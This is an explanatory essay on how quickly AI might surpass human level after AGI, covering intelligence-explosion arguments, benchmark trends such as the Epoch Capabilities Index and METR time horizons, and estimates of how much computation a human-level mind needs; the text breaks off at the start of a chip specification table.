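# How much smarter AI could become soon after human-level AGI, and how far present hardware could take it

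## What is being asked, and how is it measured?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, rather than one job such as playing chess or translating. A superintelligence would do that work much better than the best humans. Researchers have argued for more than sixty years about how long it would take to get from AGI to superintelligence, and whether it would require building more computers.

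The argument now rests on two claims. The first is that far more capable systems will follow soon after the first AI system matches human experts across the board. The second is that existing computer chips could support far more capable systems than the ones they now run. When people first framed the question this way, they measured the jumps in capability against GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in March 2023 and that later models have far surpassed. How far and how fast AI would surpass the best humans remains an open question.

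Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, compare how long each route to better AI takes. Training a new leading model takes about three months. Adapting factories to a new chip technology and producing a stock of the new chips takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years. So for AI to make large jumps within months of human-level AGI, most of the gain has to come from software. In this debate, "software" means everything that improves AI other than more or better chips: algorithms, training data, fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model) and ways of using the model.

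How far software can go on its own depends on how much hardware a given ability really needs. Imagine a company whose first human-level system takes up every chip it owns. If no program could produce the same ability with less, the company would have to wait for more chips before it got anything better. If a better program could do it on a thousandth of the chips, the company has a thousandfold reserve, and its researchers can release that reserve without buying anything. The reserve runs out at the effective limit, the point at which nobody can improve the software much further. (Chips have an effective limit too.)

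Either claim could be true without the other. The reserve could be enormous but take fifty years of research to release, in which case AI would not improve dramatically soon after reaching human level. Or software progress could stall early, and better hardware could supply the jumps in capability. Davidson and colleagues think that AI systems that design better chips, and later robots that build the factories, could drive rapid progress even if software alone could not. Very capable AI would then arrive only after long delays and much construction.

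### What "soon after" means

For both claims, human-level AGI means an AI system that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence means an AI system much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Many people define these terms differently, and the choice of definition can determine whether the gap between the two counts as short.

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, CEO of the chip company NVIDIA, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test.

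The term "AGI" is confusing partly because it combines generality with level of intelligence, which Musser separates in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn by predicting the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework, summarised in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), likewise treats intelligence as continuous and many-dimensional. On that view, we shouldn't expect AGI to arrive on a single day, so anyone who wants to measure how quickly AI improves afterwards has to choose a starting point.

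The choice of starting point can shift the answer by years. Musser recalls that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGI. If they were right, about three years have passed since AGI without a superintelligence. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that in Tom Davidson's model of AI progress, about three years pass between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. The forecast time to such systems is therefore up to about four years from the 20% level, but at most one year from the 100% level.

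Definitions of superintelligence also differ. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes it as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) requires only that the system surpass humans in virtually all domains. An AI slightly better than the best chemist, the best lawyer and so on would meet the second definition but might still be less capable than a drug company with ten thousand employees. The essay *Intermediate Superintelligence* describes this stage, in which AI modestly exceeds people at almost all economically meaningful tasks, and predicts that it would last for years and perhaps decades.

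Uneven skills, however, could make the distance from human-level AI to superintelligence short. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* cites a test of ten cognitive domains on which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57%. These models do well in mathematics and general knowledge and poorly in long-term memory. If AI keeps such an uneven profile, many of its skills will be far beyond those of a skilled human by the time its last weak skill reaches that level.

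The usual unit for differences within the human range is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread. On a normal curve, a person one SD above the mean outperforms about 84% of people, and one two SDs above outperforms about 98%. The scale can be extended beyond the best human, but there are no people at those levels to check it against.

### Counting computation

One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip or group of chips does per second. A chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s does about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. Because the quantities are so large, people compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so six OOMs are a factor of a million.

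AI companies use computation for training and inference. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers or actions, and the company pays for it each time. Much the same chips can do both, so a company that has just finished a large training run can switch those chips to inference and run many copies of the new model almost immediately.

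Effective compute measures chips and software on one scale, as the training compute that an older method would have needed to reach the same performance. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP. Later it has ten times as many chips, which do 10^26 FLOP in the same time, and its researchers have found methods that get the same result from a tenth of the computation. Its new model performs as well as the old methods would have with 10^27 FLOP. The company has 100 times more effective compute, or two OOMs, because the factors from chips and software multiply and their OOMs add.

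Genewein and colleagues do this calculation with rough real-world rates. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. They round the product, 11.25, down to ten, or one OOM a year, and warn that every factor is uncertain. If the stock of chips is fixed, only the factor of three remains, and at that pace one OOM takes about two years and three OOMs take a little over six. The claim about jumps therefore holds only if something speeds up software research well beyond its recent pace, and the candidate is AI that does the research itself.

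That factor of three measures catch-up progress, which is the fall over time in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. One of the estimates behind it tracks how much less compute it now takes to train an image classifier as good as AlexNet, a landmark system of 2012. The claim about jumps, however, concerns frontier progress, which is the rise over time in what the most capable models can do.

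No one knows of a fixed rate at which effective compute turns into ability, either. Genewein and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. If each further step in capability requires ten times more effective compute than the last, exponential growth in compute produces only linear progress. If capability grows in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially too. Davidson and colleagues use a rule of thumb from recent years, in which three OOMs of effective compute produce a jump in capability as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They use it on the condition that the recent relationship continues to hold, which is a lot to assume past human level.

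### More copies, higher speed, better thinking

Suppose a company's chips run 1,000 copies of a human-level system, and new software lets each copy do its work with a tenth of the computation. The company can now run 10,000 copies. It could instead keep 1,000 and run each up to ten times as fast, if the hardware allows. Or it could keep 1,000 copies at the old speed and use the freed computation for a larger model, or for more attempts and checks on each problem. Only this last option makes the system smarter in the narrow sense of thinking better.

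A puzzle in *Intermediate Superintelligence* illustrates the difference between thinking faster, thinking better and adding more thinkers. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other, each at 10 miles an hour, while a fly shuttles between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. How far does the fly travel? One way to find out is to add up its shorter and shorter trips as an infinite series. A simpler way is to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly must have covered 15 miles. The story goes that the mathematician John von Neumann gave the answer at once and explained that he had summed the series, which is an example of speed. Seeing that the series is unnecessary is an example of better thinking, and having a thousand more people sum the series would not have helped.

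The benefits of better thinking compound on long projects. In the essay's example, a programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as it needs, and who takes twice as long over each step, takes four times as long to finish the job. For some problems, a weaker mind never finds a workable plan, however much time it has.

Copies and speed could still matter a great deal. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that when AI systems reach expert level in AI research at running costs like today's, the computing power that a single leading developer has now could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Leading companies employ thousands. A workforce of that size might outdo any large human organisation, and so come close to superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues describe it, even if no single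 copy were smarter than a person.

Millions of copies of an AI would not be millions of times as productive as one. Chan and colleagues expect extra researchers to duplicate each other's efforts and to struggle to split up the most valuable work, and *Intermediate Superintelligence* describes a million Einsteins who spend much of their time on routine jobs or waiting for experimental results. The more interesting possibility is that the copies' research lets them build a better thinker. Having more copies would then lead to greater intelligence in the narrow sense.

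### Where the dispute began

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, though many later writers date it to 1965), named this the "intelligence explosion" and called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, turned Good's assertion into a question about returns, asking how much an AI gains when it uses its thinking to improve its own thinking. He argued that the rise would be fast. Evolution had reached *Homo sapiens* without exponentially growing effort, and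 humans had never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves larger or faster brains. He thought an AI could make that kind of improvement to itself, at first without any new chip factories.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "fast takeoff" as AI going from human level to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Davidson and colleagues now think this is very unlikely because compute is scarce and training a model takes months. They add that recent language models are arguably human-level by the standards of that earlier discussion, but no superintelligence has followed.

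Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued for a gradual rise. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of AGI is easier to build than AGI itself, so somebody will build it first, and it will already transform the world. His test, as described in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. "Gradual" is relative here, because doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. Christiano also gave the fast view about a one-in-three chance of being right.

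Much of the disagreement is now about what happens after full automation of AI research, the point at which AI systems can do all the work of an AI company's researchers. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Whether software alone could produce one depends heavily on the returns to software research, written *r*, which is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Suppose that AI researchers double the total effort ever spent on software, and that each doubling of software doubles the effective size of their workforce. The next doubling of effort will take twice as much work as the last. If *r* is 1, the workforce has also doubled, so the next doubling takes the same time. If *r* is 2, the workforce has quadrupled, so the next doubling takes half the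 time and the one after that a quarter. If *r* is 0.5, the workforce has grown by only about 40%, so each doubling takes about 40% longer than the one before and the initial acceleration from automation fades.

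## How far have models already moved beyond GPT-4?

By November 2026 the leading models were far ahead of GPT-4. The gap is hard to measure because the tests that were difficult for GPT-4 are now so easy for leading models that their scores barely differ, while GPT-4 would score close to zero on many newer tests. Two solutions are to link many tests into a single scale and to measure how long a task an AI can complete.

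### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number per model. The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Two models tested on entirely different benchmarks can still be compared if a third model was tested on both sets, because its scores indicate how much harder one set is than the other. Epoch AI makes these comparisons across all the models and benchmarks in the index at once.

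*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get 50%. If a certain gain in capability lifts that score to 73%, a second gain of the same size lifts it to 88% and a third to 95%. Scores on any one test flatten near the top, but the capability estimate can keep rising as long as harder tests exist.

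Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150, so 20 points is the gap between those two models. The scale has no natural zero, so a score of 160 doesn't mean that a model is twice as capable as one scoring 80.

GPT-4 scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166. That 40-point gap is twice the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Epoch AI re-estimates the scale as results come in, so other editions give 125.8 for GPT-4 and 167 for Astra. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that it has an ECI of 173.4, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second at 169.8.

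Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. On that faster trend, a record-setting model in mid-November 2026 should score about 168, with a 90% prediction interval from about 164.5 to 174. GPT-6 Astra scored within a point of the trend line. Fable 5.2 is about five points above it, but the uncertainty interval around a single recent model's score can be six points wide, so this result is weak evidence of a new acceleration.

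A model's ability can also vary a lot between fields, which a single overall score doesn't show. Lee gives Astra 170 on mathematics but only 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 on software engineering, even though it is two points behind Astra overall.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures the length of the tasks that a model can do. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert takes on each task, runs the AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the task's length.

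A model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, so its horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. According to METR (2026), the horizon at success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the success curve. At 80%, this becomes h × (1/4)^(1/β). A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of three hours if β were 1, and about 1.2 hours if β were 0.6.

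METR's January 2026 table put GPT-4's 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March, reached at least 16 hours. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon grew at least 270-fold in three years, doubling about every four and a half months. The pace within that period is less certain. METR's January table implied a doubling every 89 days since 2024, while the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) later put the doubling time of the 80% horizon at 4.2 months.

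METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks because too few of them are long. Of the 228 tasks in its suite, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on only five of those 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval was 2.3 times the central estimate. Once a model succeeds at nearly every task in the suite, the data can't show how long a task would have to be for the model to fail half the time. METR was already describing the suite as nearly saturated in its progress report for February 2026. Until March 2026, METR also mistakenly included a penalty term when fitting its curves, and removing it cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

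A 20% error is small compared with a 270-fold rise, so models have clearly moved far beyond GPT-4. But we can't use time horizons to determine whether progress has sped up or slowed down since the spring of 2026. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it said the results were not robust.

### Saturated tests and unfinished work

Some benchmarks have gone from almost impossible to almost solved in about a year. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% when it launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on a corrected version. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, found that no leading model scored above 0.5% when the test launched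 in March 2026. thezvi reports that Fable 5.2 had scored 79% by November.

That 79% was measured with the foundation's standard harness, the program that connects a model to the test and manages what it sees and remembers. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the same model, on the same date, scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. In this debate a harness counts as software, so part of the progress since GPT-4 is in the programs around the model rather than in the model itself.

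Results on ordinary work are much less impressive. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the output by the standards staff apply to colleagues. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including the two that then topped the ECI, and none met the standard for an employee. Hong and colleagues say the gap exists partly because benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train their models towards them.

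So a rise of 47 points on the ECI probably overstates how much more useful the models have become in a job. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. That definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, but he still finds areas within it where the model falls well behind humans.

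### What a "generation" means

The steps between OpenAI's numbered models have differed in size and in what produced them, so "another GPT-3 to GPT-4", a common way to describe a jump in capability, is not a standard unit. The table uses METR's first task suite, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), because it covers all four models. The compute ratios are rough third-party estimates, since OpenAI did not publish the figures for GPT-4 or GPT-5.

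| Step | Increase in training compute | Change in 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | about 100-fold | 2 seconds to 9 seconds |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | about 70-fold | 9 seconds to 5 minutes |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | probably less than 10-fold | 5 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes |

The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 used by far the smallest increase in training compute but still multiplied the time horizon about 27-fold, close to the 33-fold rise from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On METR's revised suite, the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 60-fold, although neither model had changed. The step was also big on the ECI, at 24 points.

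Companies choose version numbers for commercial as well as technical reasons, so a higher number doesn't always mean more training compute. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, probably used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4. Epoch AI argued in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5, released less than six months later, probably used less than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found that it could get more for its money by giving a smaller model extra training in reasoning. GPT-5 still scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the ECI.

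### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast in these terms in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He expected effective compute to rise another 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, which he thought would bring a second jump about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expected further gains from "unhobbling", his term for changes such as letting models reason at length and use tools.

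Aschenbrenner's forecast for effective compute covers the four years from GPT-4's release to March 2027. Most of that period has passed, and the forecast looks too high. He predicted a 100,000-fold rise, which is five orders of magnitude (OOMs), or 1.25 a year. At the rough rate of one OOM a year that Genewein and colleagues use, the rise by March 2027 would be about four OOMs, a tenth of what he predicted. Counting the gain from reasoning models as effective compute could close most of the gap, but Aschenbrenner put reasoning in a separate category, and the yearly rate may already include some of the gain.

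Aschenbrenner's forecast of the results has been more accurate. The 50% time horizon rose about 150-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and at least 270-fold from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, a year before his deadline. However, equal ratios of task length do not necessarily mean equal jumps in intelligence. Aschenbrenner also thought it plausible that models would be able to do the job of an AI researcher by 2027. Current systems fall short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, so they have not clearly reached that level. He seems to have been roughly right about the size of the jump on tests, but wrong about how much of it would come from effective compute as he counted it.

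### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long series of steps before it answers. Companies train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct answers. This gave companies two new ways to use more computation, by adding this training and by letting the model reason for longer each time somebody uses it.

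Epoch AI measures such a change by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a company would have had to multiply training compute to get the same improvement without the change. To estimate it, researchers compare reasoning models with similar models that lack the extra training, then check how much additional training compute it used to take to raise scores by that amount. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates a gain of very roughly tenfold on tests where reasoning helps, such as mathematics and science.

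A tenfold gain is about a year of progress at the recent rate. The ECI has climbed at 14 points a year for about two years, whereas a one-time gain would have raised it once and then let it return to 6 points a year. The faster growth has lasted most likely because companies kept increasing both the amount of reinforcement learning and the length of the models' working. They could do so quickly because they started from a low base. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the training budget, it can grow no faster than the budget, so the faster trend may be temporary. Scores up to November 2026 show no slowdown.

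### What the gains cost

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, objects that such steady progress has depended on exponentially growing inputs. *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) cites an early OpenAI result in which a language model's error falls in proportion to training compute raised to the power of −0.05. Halving the error therefore takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. Companies could afford such increases because they began with small budgets, but they can't multiply their spending indefinitely. Having models work longer also makes every use more expensive. In one recent result, Fable 5.2 beat the previous best Claude model by nearly nine points on AutomationBench, a gain thezvi attributes essentially to higher spending.

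The usual reply is that prices fall quickly once a capability exists. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, the new model scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also announces a model that is stronger than its predecessor and has a lower price per word.

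Falling prices only partly address Ord's objection, because most of the decline reflects catch-up progress. The first model to reach a new level may still need far more computation than earlier models. But cheaper models free up chips for running more copies or letting models work longer, so some of the savings help advance the frontier.

Ord's point matters more after human-level AGI than before, because for some months a company would have roughly the chips it started with. At the rates Genewein and colleagues use, better algorithms supply a little under half of the yearly OOM of effective compute. On the rough assumption that ECI points keep pace with effective compute, a fixed stock of chips would cut the gain from 14 points a year to about 6. AI systems would then have to make software research more than twice as fast to keep up the present trend.

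Since GPT-4, models have made a jump about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, at least in task length. It took three years with people directing the research, which makes one part of the claim about jumps less exotic. To repeat it within a year of human-level AGI, AI would have to improve three times as fast as it recently has, and if the chips stayed fixed, software research would have to go about seven times as fast. We can't tell from trends before AGI whether automated researchers would manage that, or whether the next jump would need more effective compute than the last. No ECI score marks human-level AGI either, so even if we forecast a model's score correctly, we wouldn't know how far beyond the best humans it was.

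## How much computing does a human-level mind need, and how much do present chips supply?

The human brain, which uses about 20 watts, does enough computation for human-level thought. A computer that could do as much would need only the right program. *But won't we run out of data*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that because a whole person uses about 100 watts, a general intelligence can in principle run on the power of a large light bulb.

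The argument gives an upper limit on how much computing a mind needs, and the true minimum may be much lower. Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when you know of only one other. You can count its bricks to learn how many are enough, but not how few a better design would need.

### Carlsmith's four methods

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) tried to quantify this argument. A philosopher by training, he consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He used four methods and put most weight on one based on counting the brain's signals.

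Brain cells called neurons signal to each other with electrical pulses, or spikes, which pass through junctions called synapses. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks a neuron most plausibly spikes between once a second and once every ten seconds. A simple model of what a spike does at a synapse takes about one FLOP, and he allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. Multiplying the three gives:

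(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per spike) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

A simulation of the brain must also compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for this, which for about 10^11 neurons again gives a total between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks that learning plausibly fits within the same range, and that the brain's other chemical and electrical signals add little because they are slower, rarer or less precise. Some researchers have built much more detailed models of single neurons, which could imply 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. But neurons are noisy and often duplicate each other's work, so a program might not need to model each one. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing.

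His second method starts with the computing needed to do the job of one part of the brain, a job computers can already do, and scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina does the equivalent of 10^9 calculations a second. The whole brain is between 10^3 and 10^6 times as large, depending on whether one compares mass, energy use, synapses or something else, which gives 10^12 to 10^15. But Moravec counted only edge and motion detection, and the retina does more. Neural networks that predict the retina's actual output use perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to 10^16 to 10^20 for the whole brain.

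The same method can be applied to the visual cortex. A program that classifies ten images a second, about the human rate, needs 10^10 FLOP/s. If it does the job of 1% of the visual cortex and would need 100 times more computation to match people fully, the whole brain would need between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls such inputs "very made-up".

The two remaining methods give looser guidance. One starts from the minimum energy physically needed to erase information. At that limit, an ideal computer could do about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s on 20 watts, although Carlsmith does not treat this as a strict ceiling for the brain. The other method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Christiano's rough version suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less, while the research group AI Impacts gets 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

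Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. The two figures are six orders of magnitude apart and the field has no consensus, so 10^15 is a best guess. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. He also assumes throughout that the computer has enough memory and can access it quickly enough, and this assumption is the main point of dispute.

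### The case for a single gaming GPU

Steven Byrnes, who researches how brain-like AI might work, argues for a lower figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He starts from Carlsmith's synapse calculation but assumes 10^14 synapses instead of up to 10^15, and one FLOP per spike instead of up to 100, which lowers the range to between 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s.

Byrnes then argues that a sensible program would not imitate neurons at all. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, which takes vastly less work than simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. Similarly, the Super Nintendo of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz, yet a programmer struggled to reproduce one perfectly on a 3-gigahertz computer, a thousand times faster. Rougher imitations had run the same games on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s. For this reason, Byrnes would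 cut the brain figure by perhaps another factor of 100, though he admits that he offers no justification for that number. He settles on 10^14 FLOP/s as a cautious upper limit.

Byrnes's estimate of memory is more surprising, at about 10 gigabytes (GB) for the whole cortex, the brain's outer layer. He starts from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, which would probably fit into 100 GB. He guesses that it holds 100 times as much as any person knows about the subjects it covers, from grammar to celebrity gossip, so a person's knowledge of those subjects would take up about 1 GB. He thinks this knowledge occupies at least a tenth of the cortex, which gives the total of about 10 GB, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse.

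In 2024 Byrnes raised the figure to 100 GB, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The correction matters more than he acknowledges, because 100 GB would not fit on the card he had in mind, Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, which has 24 GB of memory. He kept his odds because they already allowed for such errors. He also thinks that most of what a person knows goes unused during any one thought, so a program would rarely need to read all of it.

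Byrnes put the odds at 75% that a high-end gaming computer of January 2023 could run a human-level system at human speed, and at 85% that one on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or better. By "human-level" he means as good at science as John von Neumann, which is a high bar. But he allows researchers three years to make the program efficient after the method becomes widely known, so his figure does not describe the first such system. The median forecast for a similar question on the website Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 3,000 times Byrnes's figure. He suspects that those forecasters had in mind a much larger version of existing language models.

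Yudkowsky's estimate is far lower still. Byrnes quotes him as saying that a superintelligence could probably write a human-equivalent program for a 286, a 1982 Intel chip, and that human researchers might eventually get AGI onto a home computer from 1995. Such a computer ran at around 100 million cycles a second, so a mind running on it would need about a millionth of the computing power Byrnes estimates. Byrnes knows of no written justification for these claims. He especially doubts the one about the 286, because the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which seems too little to hold what a person knows about the world. Yudkowsky also guessed that people might take a hundred or a thousand years to get close to fitting AGI on the 1995 computer, so even if he is right, his estimate has little bearing on the first few years after AGI.

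Chess gives some reason to think the minimum could be well below the brain's figure. Christiano has pointed out that a program with a "brain" much smaller than an insect's can play chess far better than any person. Byrnes roughly checked this and found that a superhuman chess network has fewer than 50 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. Evolution never selected people for chess and hardly had time to select them for science, so science may also need less computing than the brain uses. But science makes heavier use of the brain than chess does, and nobody knows how much less would be enough.

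### Why a brain may not fit on a GPU

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and computer hardware, agrees with Byrnes about the brain's rate of operations but not about what it takes to reproduce them. In *Brain Efficiency* he argues that Carlsmith's range is too wide because it includes too many poorly informed estimates. His most important objections appear in the comments on Byrnes's post, and they concern how a GPU works. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that AI companies mostly use.)

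A GPU reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies dense matrices, tables of numbers with every cell filled. Most pairs of neurons have no connection, so a table of the brain's connections is mostly zeros, and the GPU does as much work for a zero as for any other number. Cannell estimates that a dense version of the brain's 10^14 synapses would have at least 10^15 entries. The GPU would have to update all of them about 100 times a second, even though few neurons fire at any moment. That comes to 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure.

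Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data from its memory to its processor, is a tighter constraint. A GPU moves less data per operation when it applies each stored number to many inputs at once. A single mind has one stream of thought and may use a number only once each time the chip fetches it. Cannell assumes about one byte of traffic per operation, so 10^14 operations a second would need 10^14 bytes a second. An RTX 4090 can move 10^12 bytes a second, and it would take about 100 of them to supply that bandwidth.

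Cannell thinks a compressed version of the brain would not avoid this, because compact programs need more computation. A compact network uses all its parameters to answer any question, whereas a large, sparse one uses only the few relevant to it. On this view, Byrnes cannot combine the small memory of a compressed brain with the low operation count of a sparse one.

Byrnes replies that GPT-3 is evidence against such a trade-off. If compression required a lot of computation, the brain should do far more thinking per FLOP than GPT-3. He estimates that something like a single thought, which takes the brain 0.3 seconds, uses about 3 × 10^11 FLOP in GPT-3 and about 3 × 10^12 in the brain's language areas. Cannell recalculates and gets 8 × 10^11 for GPT-3 and between 3 × 10^11 and 3 × 10^12 for the brain, which makes them roughly equal. Neither calculation supports a large advantage for the brain,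 so Byrnes has the stronger argument here, at least for language. But his argument depends on treating one pass through GPT-3 as equivalent to a human thought, and GPT-3 could do much less than people can.

Byrnes later conceded Cannell's point that a system that is still learning may need much more storage than its finished knowledge takes up, because it has to track a huge number of possible ideas, most of them wrong. He now counts memory bandwidth as a real reason for doubt. But he guesses that this tracking matters in less than 1% of the brain's operations, and that programmers could work around it.

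Experience with language models supports Cannell's view that memory limits chips before arithmetic does. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) analyses a large language model running on modern chips and finds that when the model writes its answer, moving data takes longer than arithmetic. Companies get round this by serving many users together, so that the chips fetch the model's parameters once and use them for hundreds of conversations. Cannell's figures in *Brain Efficiency* imply a similar gain from sharing. He calculates that one GPU of 2021 could do enough arithmetic for a brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed, so it would take about 1,000 GPUs to hold one brain-sized network, and those GPUs could then run about 1,000 copies of it. His objections therefore count heavily against running a human-level mind on one gaming card, but much less against running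 large numbers of them in a data centre, provided the copies can share their parameters.

### What present chips supply

Nvidia sells its GB200 and GB300 data-centre chips in racks of 72. Epoch AI gives the specifications for a whole rack, so dividing by 72 gives the figures for one chip.

| Chip | Arithmetic speed | Number format | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
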